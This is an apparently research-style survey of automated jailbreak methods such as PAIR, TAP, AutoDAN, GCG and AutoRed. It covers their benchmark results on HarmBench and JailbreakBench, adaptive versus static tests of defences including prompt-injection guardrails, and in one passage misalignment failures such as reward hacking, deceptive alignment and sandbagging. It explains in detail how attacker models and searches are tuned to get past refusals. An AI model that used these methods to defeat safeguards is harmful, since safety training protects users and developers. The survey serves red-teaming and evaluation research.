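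The search stops after 100 iterations, or sooner if the start of the target's response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. This crude check can count an evasive answer as a success. On a powerful graphics processor, the search took about 12 minutes per behaviour against Llama 2, compared with about 15 for GCG.

In an experiment on Llama 2, most of the gain in success rate came from the search, but starting from a good hand-written prototype also clearly helped. Sent unchanged, the prototype worked on 2% of 520 AdvBench requests, by the same refusal-phrase test. A genetic search that started from a plain instruction of similar length reached 27%. Starting the search from the prototype instead raised this to 42%, having GPT-4 do the rewriting raised it to 56%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 61%.

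AutoDAN's result is still strictly a template, because the optimized text stays separate from the request. Liu and colleagues tried the text they had produced for one request on the next 20. It worked about 81% of the time on Vicuna but only 28% on Llama 2, the more resistant model, so much of the optimization on Llama 2 had fitted the text to a single request.

### PAIR and TAP

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method by Chao, Robey and colleagues, a second language model, the attacker, writes the whole prompt for the behaviour instead of using fixed text. The attacker's instructions serve as the template. Three versions of these instructions tell it to rely on logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play, and their success rates differ greatly. Each version includes sample prompts and explains why they might work.

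The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the score, assesses what to improve, and writes a new prompt. The attacker keeps the full history of its attempts, while the target sees every prompt as the start of a new conversation. The attacker therefore uses the text of the target's response to write the next test case, which GPTFUZZER does not do.

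By default, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations, called streams, with up to three attempts in each. It stops at the first success or after 90 queries. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR averages 34 seconds and less than three US cents per behaviour against Vicuna, without a graphics processor.

PAIR uses many short streams because long ones added little. When streams could run to 12 attempts, the first or second was most likely to succeed, and in streams longer than 50 attempts the attacker tended to repeat itself. The attacker writes the first prompt in each stream before the target has responded, so some of PAIR's successes involve no refinement. To learn whether adaptation helped, a tester has to check which attempt succeeded.

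Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 93% of behaviours with the attacker's full instructions, 87% without the self-assessment and 76% without the sample prompts. The researchers observed that removing the sample prompts also made the attacker's prompts more direct and less creative. In a separate comparison of attacker models, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of behaviours and the larger GPT-3.5 on 69%, perhaps because GPT-3.5's safety training made it less likely to write adversarial prompts.

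*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which builds on PAIR by exploring several revisions of each prompt at once. Each round begins with branching, in which the attacker writes four new versions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator, also a language model, removes versions that are no longer requests for the original behaviour. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise, TAP keeps the ten best prompts and starts another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

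*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a search that carries only a fixed number of the best candidates from one step to the next:

S_{t+1} = TopK_W(P_valid; r)

P_valid is the set of prompts that are still on topic, r is the evaluator's score, and W is the number of prompts kept after each round. Without this limit, writing four versions of every prompt for ten rounds would produce more than a million prompts (4¹⁰) in the last round alone. With W set to 10, the first two rounds produce at most 4 and 16 prompts and the other eight produce at most 40 each, for a maximum of 340.

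Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts separately on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 harmful requests.

| Version of TAP | Share of requests jailbroken | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the check for off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching did worst, even though it had 40 fresh starts per request to make up for its smaller number of prompts. Without the off-topic check, the attacker in the lemon cake example could drift towards questions about the history of baking. The target would answer these, so they could take up all ten places and leave the search with no on-topic prompts to improve.

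GPT-4 guided the search and also assigned the final scores in this table, so TAP may have found some responses that GPT-4 wrongly scored as successes. Mehrotra and colleagues also judged responses by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and report similar results when comparing TAP with PAIR and GCG.

### Persuasion without feedback

PAP also uses a second model to write prompts, but it has no loop. It takes a behaviour and a list of persuasion techniques, and the second model rewrites the request once for each technique, then stops. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used five techniques in its experiments, so the target gave five responses per request and the final score depended on a selection among them.

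PAP's prompts are model-agnostic, but the scoring can select among them using the target's answers. If a behaviour counts as broken when any of five prompts works, PAP gets five chances, and different techniques may work on different models.

Chao and colleagues based PAIR's three strategies on the research that introduced PAP, so a tester who runs both gets less variety than they might expect from two methods. But PAIR can revise a persuasive prompt after a refusal, while PAP moves on to the next technique.

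### Random search, and GCG's search without a template

The random-search attack in JailbreakBench combines a hand-written template, which provides the scenario, with a string of tokens that a program can change freely. The program looks for a string that makes the target model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. It replaces some tokens at random, checks the new probability of an agreeable opening, and keeps the change only if the probability has risen. It continues until the attack succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

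Random search needs token probabilities from the target model but not gradients, which show how a change in the input would affect the output. It can therefore work through an interface that returns those probabilities but keeps the model's parameters private. Each trial uses a query, and most trials fail. A good template and starting string shorten the search.

GCG minimizes the same kind of loss but uses no scenario and changes only the suffix of tokens it adds to the request. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens, tests a batch of candidates, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or about 256,000 queries per behaviour. Published times for a single test case range from about 15 minutes to nearly two hours on the same type of processor, depending on the model and whether the search stops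 early.

GCG doesn't use a template, so it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of a persuasive scenario and can find weaknesses that no human prompt would reveal. The lack of a template also makes its suffixes easy for a perplexity filter to detect. On prompts written for Vicuna, Liu and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 23 for the hand-written prototype, 46 for AutoDAN and 1,532 for GCG.

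### Where template methods now stand

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 34 jailbreak methods into seven classes by their main mechanism. The classes are attacks that use the target's probabilities or gradients (nine methods), attacks built on a human-designed strategy (eight), attacks written by a language model (six), multi-turn conversations (five), attacks on specific flaws such as weak handling of some languages (three), small rearrangements of the text (two), and mutated templates (one, GPTFUZZER).

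The three largest classes account for 23 of the 34 methods. Xu and colleagues conclude that these classes dominate the field while template methods appear less often, and they attribute this to effectiveness, generality and ease of use. Methods that contain templates also fall into several of their classes, as the table shows. A method's diversity rating is low if it produces fewer than 10 variants for one behaviour, medium if it produces 10 to 100, and high if it produces more than 100.

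| Method | Hand-written material | Information from the target during the search | Class | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | The complete template | None | Strategy | Low |
| PAP | A list of persuasion techniques | None | Strategy | Medium |
| GPTFUZZER | A pool of templates | Whether each prompt succeeded | Template | Medium |
| AutoDAN | One prototype prompt | Probabilities | Probability or gradient | Medium |
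| Template with random search | One template | Probabilities | Probability or gradient | Medium |
| PAIR, TAP | Instructions to the attacker | Full responses | Language model | High |
| GCG | None beyond the target string | Gradients | Probability or gradient | Low |

AutoDAN takes its name and its prototype prompt from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of role-play prompts. The entries for DAN, AutoDAN and random search are under another heading, although all three use a ready-made text with a slot for the request. Mehrotra and colleagues instead counted optimized templates as template attacks. Few published methods now rely purely on mutating templates, but other search methods still often use hand-written templates as material.

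The diversity ratings are rough. PAIR is rated "high," which should mean more than 100 variants, but it stops at 90 prompts by default. The ratings are also based on the number of variants, not on how much they differ. Fifty rewordings of one role-play scenario would be rated "medium," even though a model that has learned to recognize the scenario might refuse them all.

### The dependence on seeds

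Xu and colleagues criticize most existing attacks for relying on human guidance, which tends to produce repetitive prompts with fixed patterns. Yu and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit in GPTFUZZER. Its new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones, and the method has difficulty discovering new kinds of attack. In AutoDAN, Liu and colleagues deliberately limited variation to keep the population close to the prototype, because the prototype had already worked in some settings.

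GPTFUZZER's results show how much the starting pool of templates matters. Yu and colleagues gave the program up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions on which all 77 hand-written templates had failed against Llama 2.

| Templates in the starting pool | Questions jailbroken, out of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| The five most successful on Llama 2 | 46 | 22 |
| All that had worked on at least one question | 45 | 106 |
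| All 77 | 43 | 178 |
| Only those that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

The five best templates appear eight times as efficient as the full pool, but finding them took an earlier test of 7,700 queries to the same model. Spread over the 46 questions, that test adds 167 queries to each, which eliminates the advantage. In the last row, templates that had failed on every question still led to success on nearly half of the hardest ones, though the search was slower. Mehrotra and colleagues describe GPTFUZZER as needing jailbreaks that already succeed, which is too strong if they mean success against the model being tested.

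These figures measure success, but the criticism is about variety, and a program can jailbreak all 46 questions with close variants of one template. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods leave much of the space of possible attacks untested. They plotted prompts from several generators by meaning and found that those from GCG, AutoDAN and a third method overlapped heavily with the original requests. Such a plot reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so it shows the overlap only roughly.

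AutoRed, their alternative, starts from a persona instead of a template or a harmful request. The persona is a short description of an imaginary person, taken from a large public collection. AutoRed prompts a language model to write a harmful instruction from that person's point of view, and using many personas makes the instructions varied. For this step, Diao and colleagues chose a model that follows instructions well but has weak safety training, so that it would seldom refuse.

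A second model, the verifier, predicts how many target models will respond unsafely to an instruction, so that not every instruction has to be sent to several models. The search uses the target models mainly at the start, to train the verifier. The researchers tried a small batch of instructions on six fairly small models and gave each instruction one point for every model that produced an unsafe response. The verifier learned to estimate this score of 0 to 6 from the instruction alone. Instructions with low predicted scores go back to the writing model for revision, and those with high scores enter the final collection.

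The result was one set of 820 instructions with the top score and another of 6,342 with a score of 5. Diao and colleagues tested them on eight larger models that were not used in the search. GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 82% of the instructions in the top set, compared with 6% for a set of GPTFUZZER prompts.

Part of that difference comes from selection, since AutoRed kept only instructions that its verifier expected to work on all or nearly all of six models. The comparison also includes ReNeLLM, which starts from seed requests, rewrites them and places each one inside another task, such as completing a table. On GPT-4o, 75% of its prompts succeeded, so an attack can rely on seeds and still be effective. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, only 10% of ReNeLLM's prompts succeeded, compared with 44% of AutoRed's top set, which supports the claim that AutoRed's prompts transfer better to other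 models.

Without seeds, AutoRed is an open-ended search rather than a task-specific test. It generates both the task and the prompt, and its judge assesses only whether the response is harmful, so its success rate cannot be compared with HarmBench's.

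## When model-agnostic tests miss a model's own weaknesses

A tester can send a finished collection of prompts, such as AutoRed's, to every new model. This takes little work, and the scores are easy to compare because each model receives the same prompts. But the prompts come from experience with earlier models, and a new model may have different weaknesses. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is safe or the prompts missed its weak points.

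### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

A generator is model-agnostic if a tester can use it on any model, while a test case is model-agnostic if its writer used no information from the target model and every model receives it unchanged.

PAIR is a model-agnostic generator because it needs only the target's replies, which any chatbot provides, but the test cases it generates depend on the target. Suppose a tester runs PAIR on two models with the lemon cake behaviour. One model refuses, and the other offers a recipe for a plain cake. The attacker revises its prompt based on each model's reply, so after a few rounds the two models are receiving different prompts.

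Test cases range from fixed templates, which don't depend on the target, to the fully adapted prompts of PAIR, TAP and GCG. Transfer tests are in between. They are adapted to a model other than the target, and how well they fit the target depends on how similar the two models are. For example, HarmBench's GCG-Transfer optimizes its suffixes jointly on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models, and the tester then sends them to every model. They are transfer tests for every model except those four, to which they are adapted.

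JailbreakBench leaves the choice of attack open, so testers can use adaptive attacks. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) does this by using the benchmark's entries as starting points for an adaptive search. The same paper describes JailbreakBench as relying on a static set of prompts and implicitly assuming attackers who do not adapt. That description is accurate for a tester who downloads the stored prompts and replays them, but not for the benchmark's design.

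### Why a low score is only a lower bound

The argument against relying on fixed tests has three premises:

1. Models fail in different places, because their developers trained them on different data and in different ways.
2. A test fixed in advance mostly samples places where earlier models failed, because those failures are how its writers learned what to include.
3. A model's vulnerability depends on all the prompts that a user could send, not only on those in the test.

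If these are true, a low score shows that a model is at least that vulnerable, but it puts no upper limit on the vulnerability. The mathematics is short. Let B be the list of behaviours and S(y) the set of test cases for behaviour y. The share of behaviours on which at least one test case succeeds is

V_S(f) = (1/|B|) Σ max c(f(x), y), with x in S(y)

As in HarmBench's formula, f(x) is the target's response to x and c is the judge. The maximum is therefore 1 if any test case for y works. The model's full vulnerability, V(f), has the same formula, except that x can be any prompt at all. Adding prompts to a set can raise its maximum but never lower it, so

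V_S(f) ≤ V(f)

An ASR that counts test cases instead of behaviours is also a lower bound, because the average over several test cases can't exceed their maximum.

The inequality also holds for adapted tests, where S(y) is the set of prompts the search tried, which is still a tiny part of all possible prompts. The first two premises are needed only to explain why fixed tests are likely to fall further short. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that models are ranked correctly. A model that scores 3% may still be more vulnerable than one that scores 10%.

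The score is a reliable lower bound only if the judge never counts refusals as successes. A judge that sometimes does can give a positive score to a model that never complied.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench can also miss weaknesses because they collect only one response to each prompt, using greedy decoding. Many deployed models choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found additional harmful behaviour by sampling more responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) likewise found risky continuations close to responses that looked safe.

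### Two invented models with the same score

An invented example has two models, Ash and Birch, a list of 100 behaviours and three styles of prompt. The shared test suite contains only the first two styles, because earlier models were weak against them. Those models refused prompts in the third style, so nobody thought it worth including.

| Prompt style | In the shared suite? | Behaviours on which Ash complies | Behaviours on which Birch complies |
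|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 60 |

Suppose no behaviour appears in more than one row for the same model. The suite then succeeds on 4 of the 100 behaviours for each model, so a developer choosing between Ash and Birch would see no difference. The full figures, however, are 6 for Ash and 64 for Birch.

A tester now runs an adapted search, with up to 30 attempts per behaviour. The search starts with the familiar styles, but Birch refuses less firmly as the wording moves towards the third style, so the search continues in that direction. It finds the four known failures on each model, one of Ash's two failures in the third style, and 45 of Birch's 60. The scores are now 5% for Ash and 49% for Birch.

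The search has separated the models, although it still underestimates both. If Birch had refused every prompt in the same words until one worked, the search would have had nothing to guide it and might have reported another tie. Once the suite's writers know about the third style, they can add it. That would help with later models that share Birch's weakness, but not with a model whose weakness is in a fourth style.

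### HarmBench's results by model

The first HarmBench run, from early 2024, tests the argument. Its figures give the share of test cases that succeeded across all 400 text behaviours. The models are now old, so the figures are useful as history but not as a guide to current systems.

| Target model | Human Jailbreaks (fixed templates) | PAIR | TAP | TAP-Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 24.5% | 46.8% | 47.7% | 62.3% |
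| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 2.8% | 35.0% | 39.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 11.3% | 39.3% | 43.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 2.6% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 58.5% |
| Claude 1 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% |

On the fixed templates, the two November OpenAI models and Claude 1 are practically tied, at between 2.4% and 2.8%. With PAIR, the OpenAI models are at 35.0% and 33.0%, and Claude 1 is at 10.0%. This resembles the case of Ash and Birch, with two qualifications. The first is that the Human Jailbreaks score is an average over several templates for each behaviour, while PAIR submits one prompt that it has already selected by trial. The second is that Claude's scores also include the effect of its filter.

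The two versions of GPT-3.5 show how a fixed test can exaggerate an improvement. Between June and November 2023, the success rate of the templates fell by almost nine tenths, while PAIR's fell by only a quarter. Over the same period, the success rate of undisguised requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. On the November version, putting a request into a well-known jailbreak template made it much less likely to succeed than sending it undisguised. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned to recognize the templates.

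Maple and colleagues found something similar in the MLCommons benchmark, where three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to the plain requests. They suggest that such a model may be refusing prompts because they look like jailbreaks, not because of what they ask for. They also say that the model may be robust or may not have understood the altered prompt, or that the judge may have erred.

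Fixed templates are sometimes the stronger test. On Zephyr 7B, a model whose developers did not train it to avoid harmful output, they succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 58.8% for PAIR. They also beat PAIR on SOLAR and Mistral 7B, which had no specific safety training either. A model with few defences fails almost any test, but fixed templates miss more on models that have learned to resist them.

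The results also support the premise that different models have different weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues compared six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that attack success rates were stable within a family but varied widely between families. GCG, for example, succeeded on 30% to 38% of behaviours for the three Llama 2 models and on 66% to 67% for the two Vicuna models. Size made no consistent difference, and the researchers conclude that training data and methods matter far more.

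Models also differed in which category of harm was easiest to elicit. It was misinformation for the Llama 2 and GPT models, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs for Baichuan 2 and Starling. A test that concentrated on one of these categories could therefore favour one group of models over the other.

Stability within model families is partly good for shared tests, because a weakness in one model is a reasonable guide to weaknesses in others from the same family. But the two versions of GPT-3.5 scored very differently on the templates, so similarity within a family can disappear when the developer changes the training.

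### R2D2, a model trained against one generator

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), to resist GCG, starting from the openly available Mistral 7B base model. R2D2 shows how a defence can succeed against one kind of test while barely reducing another weakness.

GCG is too slow to start afresh at every training step, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 test cases throughout. Each of the 500 training steps works as follows:

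1. The program draws eight test cases from the pool.
2. It improves each one with five steps of GCG against the model in its current state.
3. It trains the model to resist the improved test cases.

After every 50 steps, the program resets 20% of the pool, to keep the test cases varied. The training minimizes a sum of three losses:

L_total = L_away + L_toward + L_SFT

L_away = −log(1 − P(t | x))

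L_toward = −log P(refusal | x)

P(t | x) is the probability that the model answers test case x with t, the agreeable opening that GCG tries to elicit. The first loss trains the model to make that opening less likely. When P(t | x) falls from 0.5 to 0.1, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The second loss makes a standard refusal more likely. The third is computed on ordinary conversations and helps keep the model useful.

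Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours against R2D2 and 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of the most resistant models they tested. Their full results for all 400 text behaviours, shown below, differ slightly from these figures. Zephyr is the natural baseline because it has the same base model as R2D2 but was not trained to refuse.

| Generator | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
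|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP-Transfer | 69.3% | 54.3% | 7.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 did better than Zephyr against every generator, but the improvement varied widely. GCG's success rate fell by 64 percentage points, PAIR's by 11 and TAP's by 6. The ranking of the two defended models also depends on the generator. R2D2 looks much safer than Llama 2 against GCG but less safe in every other row.

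TAP-Transfer succeeded against R2D2 54.3% of the time, even though the researchers had developed its prompts on GPT-4 and did not adapt them to R2D2. A tester who had only the fixed templates might have thought the problem nearly solved, because the templates' success rate fell by about four fifths. GCG also found very little, although it had full access to R2D2's parameters and adapted every test case to it. Training had made the agreeable opening so improbable that GCG could no longer reduce its loss.

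For R2D2, the kind of prompt mattered more than whether it was adapted to the model. R2D2 had been trained against strings of optimized tokens but not against fluent persuasion, so tests written in fluent prose revealed this weakness. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack before the resistance becomes general.

### JailbreakBench's results by model

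JailbreakBench's first results include an even sharper contrast between a fixed template and a search. Each figure is the share of the 100 behaviours on which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Chat template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG (transferred from Vicuna to the GPT models) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
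| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would all have had perfect scores on a suite made only of the Jailbreak Chat template, which succeeded on none of 100 behaviours. That result is strong evidence that the template rarely works on these models, though its true success rate on similar behaviours could still be up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. The result is not evidence about other prompts. Random search with a different template succeeded on at least 78% of behaviours for all three models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the popular template.

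Adaptation may not account for the whole difference, because the two attacks differ in at least three other ways. The random-search attack uses a different template, which its developers had optimized by hand. It makes more queries, averaging 25 per behaviour on Llama-2 and about 1,000 on GPT-4, not counting preparation. It also has access to the target's token probabilities. To isolate the effect of the search, a tester would have to run the same template with and without the search.

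On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the attack needed only two or three queries on average, which suggests that its success came mostly from the template and the starting string, not the search. On those models it was close to a fixed test. The search probably mattered more on GPT-4, where the attack used about 1,000 queries.

The AutoDAN experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, since they used the same judge before and after the search. The prototype's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 2% to 61%. However, the HarmBench version of AutoDAN succeeded on only 0.5% of behaviours for Llama 2 7B. The two teams used different rewriting models, behaviours and judges, so it isn't clear how much AutoDAN's search helps.

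Adaptive attacks can also miss a model's weaknesses. PAIR adapted its prompts to Llama-2, making 88 queries per behaviour on average, but succeeded on none. A tester who relied on PAIR alone because it is adaptive would have missed a weakness that another attack exploited on 90 of the 100 behaviours.

### Static and adaptive tests of defences

Later studies have examined the same question for defences added to a model. A static test uses attacks fixed before the tester tries them on the defence, while an adaptive test lets the attacker revise each prompt after seeing the defended system's response. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing guardrails.

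*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for a related attack, indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in a web page, email or other document that an AI agent reads while working for the user. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task, whereas the right response to a jailbreak is often to refuse. The results therefore apply to jailbreak tests only by analogy.

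The researchers tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in simulated tasks involving messages, banking, office work and travel. The static test used five fixed attacks on 420 cases. The adaptive test used six search methods, including a version of TAP, on 40 cases. For each defence, they took the success rate of the most successful attack. This rate averaged 21.7% across the seven defences in the static test and 41.8% in the adaptive test, a rise of 20.1 percentage points. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was 11.5 points.

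Running every search on all 420 cases would have taken too many resources, so He and colleagues chose 40 for the adaptive tests on which the undefended model had already failed. This selection pushes the adaptive figure up. Without any defence, the best attack's success rate also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%. A large part of the headline difference could therefore come from the choice of cases and from stronger attacks, rather than from breaking the defences. The adaptive figure also depends heavily on one genetic search, which was the most successful attack on all seven defences.

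The averages over all the attacks, instead of the best one, give a clearer picture.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Average success of static attacks | Average success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |

PIGuard is a filter that classifies each retrieved document as clean or malicious. MELON runs the agent a second time in a disguised form and checks whether it behaves suspiciously. MetaSecAlign trains the model to give less weight to instructions in documents. The three defences' scores are within 0.6 points of each other in the static test but range from 12.5% to 33.8% in the adaptive test, where PIGuard does no better than having no defence.

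On the undefended model, the adaptive attacks were no more successful on average than the static ones, even on cases chosen for their weakness, so the choice of cases and the general strength of the attacks can't easily explain why PIGuard's figure rose tenfold. A more likely reason is that PIGuard had learned to recognize the wording of known attacks, and the searches found other wordings. This is the explanation that He and colleagues give for filters in general.

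Sandwiching, which places reminders of the user's task around each document, scored about the same in the static and adaptive tests. So a static score can be accurate, but the tester can't know that without running the adaptive test. The researchers also had a competing defence to promote, which scored 2.9% in both tests and would have looked barely better than PIGuard on the static test alone.

JailbreakBench's first results for defences are static in the same sense, since they come from replayed prompts. Erase-and-Check, for example, cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 69% to 0%. This shows that the defence stops those prompts, but the test didn't measure how well it would work if PAIR could revise its prompts after each refusal.

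Zhou and Wang found that the strongest attacks before a defence adapts are not necessarily the strongest afterwards. A tester who keeps only the few attacks that worked best on an undefended model may therefore discard the one that would have worked best against the defence.

### What shared tests can still do

One reason to use shared tests is that they let researchers compare models. Mazeika and colleagues could see how GPT-3.5 changed between June and November 2023 only because they gave both versions the same templates and the same plain requests.

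Maple and colleagues send each model a set of plain requests, then the same requests in the form of known attacks. They call the difference between the two rates of safe responses the "resilience gap". Across their eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't develop new attacks, so the gap measures resistance to known ones. That may be the right measure for a buyer comparing products, or for a developer checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness.

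A second defence of shared tests is that many prompts transfer between models. In HarmBench, TAP-Transfer had an average success rate of 48.3%, compared with 45.2% for TAP, which adapted its prompts to each target. TAP-Transfer also did better on 18 of the 29 text models. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 guided the search for TAP-Transfer's prompts, while HarmBench's version of TAP used the weaker Mixtral. Even so, prompts did not have to be adapted to the target to achieve a high success rate.

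The 11 exceptions include all three Claude models, Gemini Pro, R2D2 and two of the three Llama 2 models, which make up most of the models with strong or unusual defences. On Claude 1, TAP-Transfer succeeded on 1.5% of behaviours and TAP on 7.0%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that transferred prompts are least reliable on the models that are hardest to attack. But GCG-Transfer, another transfer test, did better than both on Claude 1, at 12.1%. A varied collection of transferred prompts is therefore a better test than one from a single source.

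Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, offer evidence against the premise that each model has its own separate weaknesses. They sent 2,622 fixed prompts to 79 models and tested whether a small sample of the prompts could predict a model's overall attack success rate (ASR). Their method represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, estimates a new model's ASR from those of models with similar responses, and combines this estimate with the new model's own score on the sample.

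With 50 prompts, about 2% of the total, the combined method was good at finding the most vulnerable quarter of the models. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.25. Harmless prompts were roughly as useful for placing the models on the map as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues take this to mean that the map reflects how models respond to requests in general more than their particular vulnerabilities.

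If vulnerability is largely a general trait, a shared test can measure it well. But the method predicts a model's score on a larger set of fixed prompts, not its score under an adapted search. Birch would score low on both the sample and the full set, and its weakness would remain undiscovered. The study shows that testers can make a shared test much smaller without losing much information, but not whether the full set would have found what a determined attacker could find.

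The last objection is that adapted tests seldom involve equal effort. Random search, for example, used far more queries on GPT-4 than on Vicuna. In the prompt-injection experiments, the genetic search that did best could make 200 attempts per case, while two of the other methods were limited to 80. When the number of attempts differs, success rates partly reflect that difference. Giving every model the same limit makes the comparison fairer, but a real attacker can keep trying beyond it.

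## How much of the space of failures the benchmarks cover

A test can reveal only the kinds of failure it includes, no matter how many attempts it allows. Its coverage depends on which behaviours, or harmful tasks, it lists and which prompt styles it uses, such as role-play, persuasion or strings of optimized tokens. It also depends on the setting, which includes the language, the number of turns in the conversation, and whether the model works with images or tools.

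These three kinds of coverage multiply. A model may refuse a task in English but perform it in another language, or refuse a request made all at once but comply when it is made in pieces. Testing every combination of 400 behaviours, seven prompt styles and ten languages once would take 28,000 test cases, before adding longer conversations or tools. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls fixed suites such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench "necessarily finite", because they contain the behaviours known when they were built.

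| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviours** | 510, in seven categories | 100, in ten categories |
| **Prompt styles, first set** | 16 text generators, from three of seven classes | Four attacks, from the same three classes |
| **Language** | English | English |
| **Turns** | One prompt, one response | One prompt, one response |
| **Images** | 110 behaviours | None |
| **Tools** | None | None |
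| **Changes to the system prompt or the start of the reply** | Not used by its generators | Not allowed |

HarmBench covers a wider range of behaviours and images than JailbreakBench. The two are nearly the same in the other rows, so running both adds less coverage than a tester might expect.

### Behaviours

HarmBench's seven categories contain 22 types of harm, including malware, election interference, extortion and theft. Mazeika and colleagues compared it with nine earlier lists, counting different wordings of a task only once. The largest of these had 390 behaviours, and the other eight had between 3 and 100. HarmBench is larger than all of them only because it includes newer kinds of task involving images and copyright, without which it has 300 behaviours.

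JailbreakBench is smaller than HarmBench but includes some subjects that have no category in HarmBench, such as tailored expert advice and government decision-making. HarmBench has categories for copyright and for chemical and biological weapons, which JailbreakBench lacks. JailbreakBench has only ten behaviours per category, so its results for any one category are imprecise. If an attack fails on all ten, the true success rate for similar behaviours could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

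The lists also overlap. Of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, 27 come from HarmBench or its predecessor competition, 18 come from AdvBench, and 55 are original. The 27 shared behaviours are about 5% of HarmBench's 510. The original behaviours could still closely resemble some in HarmBench, because they are classified only by where they came from.

The choice of source can change the result, as PAIR's success rates show.

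| Source of the behaviours | Number | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 18 | 83% | 89% | 28% |
| HarmBench or its predecessor | 27 | 81% | 70% | 44% |
| Written for JailbreakBench | 55 | 58% | 65% | 31% |

On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 37 of the 45 borrowed behaviours and 32 of the 55 new ones. A tester who used only the AdvBench behaviours would have reported 83% instead of 69%. Chao and colleagues consider the rates relatively consistent across sources and attribute the differences to the mix of categories in each. The gap is smaller on GPT-4, and the 18 AdvBench behaviours are too few for a precise estimate, but these figures are a reason to avoid comparing rates from different lists.

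Both benchmarks focus on misuse, in which a person asks for something harmful. Wei and colleagues search for other failures: reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what was intended), deceptive alignment (appearing to share the developer's aims while pursuing others), data exfiltration, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), inappropriate tool use, and manipulation of the model's written reasoning. Most of these have no counterpart in either benchmark, so a model could refuse all 610 requests and still fail in these ways.

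Wei and colleagues also give a formula for coverage, which their search has to keep above a set minimum:

C(A) = (1/k) Σ 1[max V_j(p, M(p)) > τ_j], with p in A

A is the set of prompts, k is the number of categories, and M(p) is the model's response to prompt p. V_j scores how badly the response fails in category j, from 0 to 1, and τ_j is the threshold for that category. The bracket equals 1 if the response to at least one prompt scores above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the search finds failures in four of six categories, C(A) is 4/6, or about 67%.

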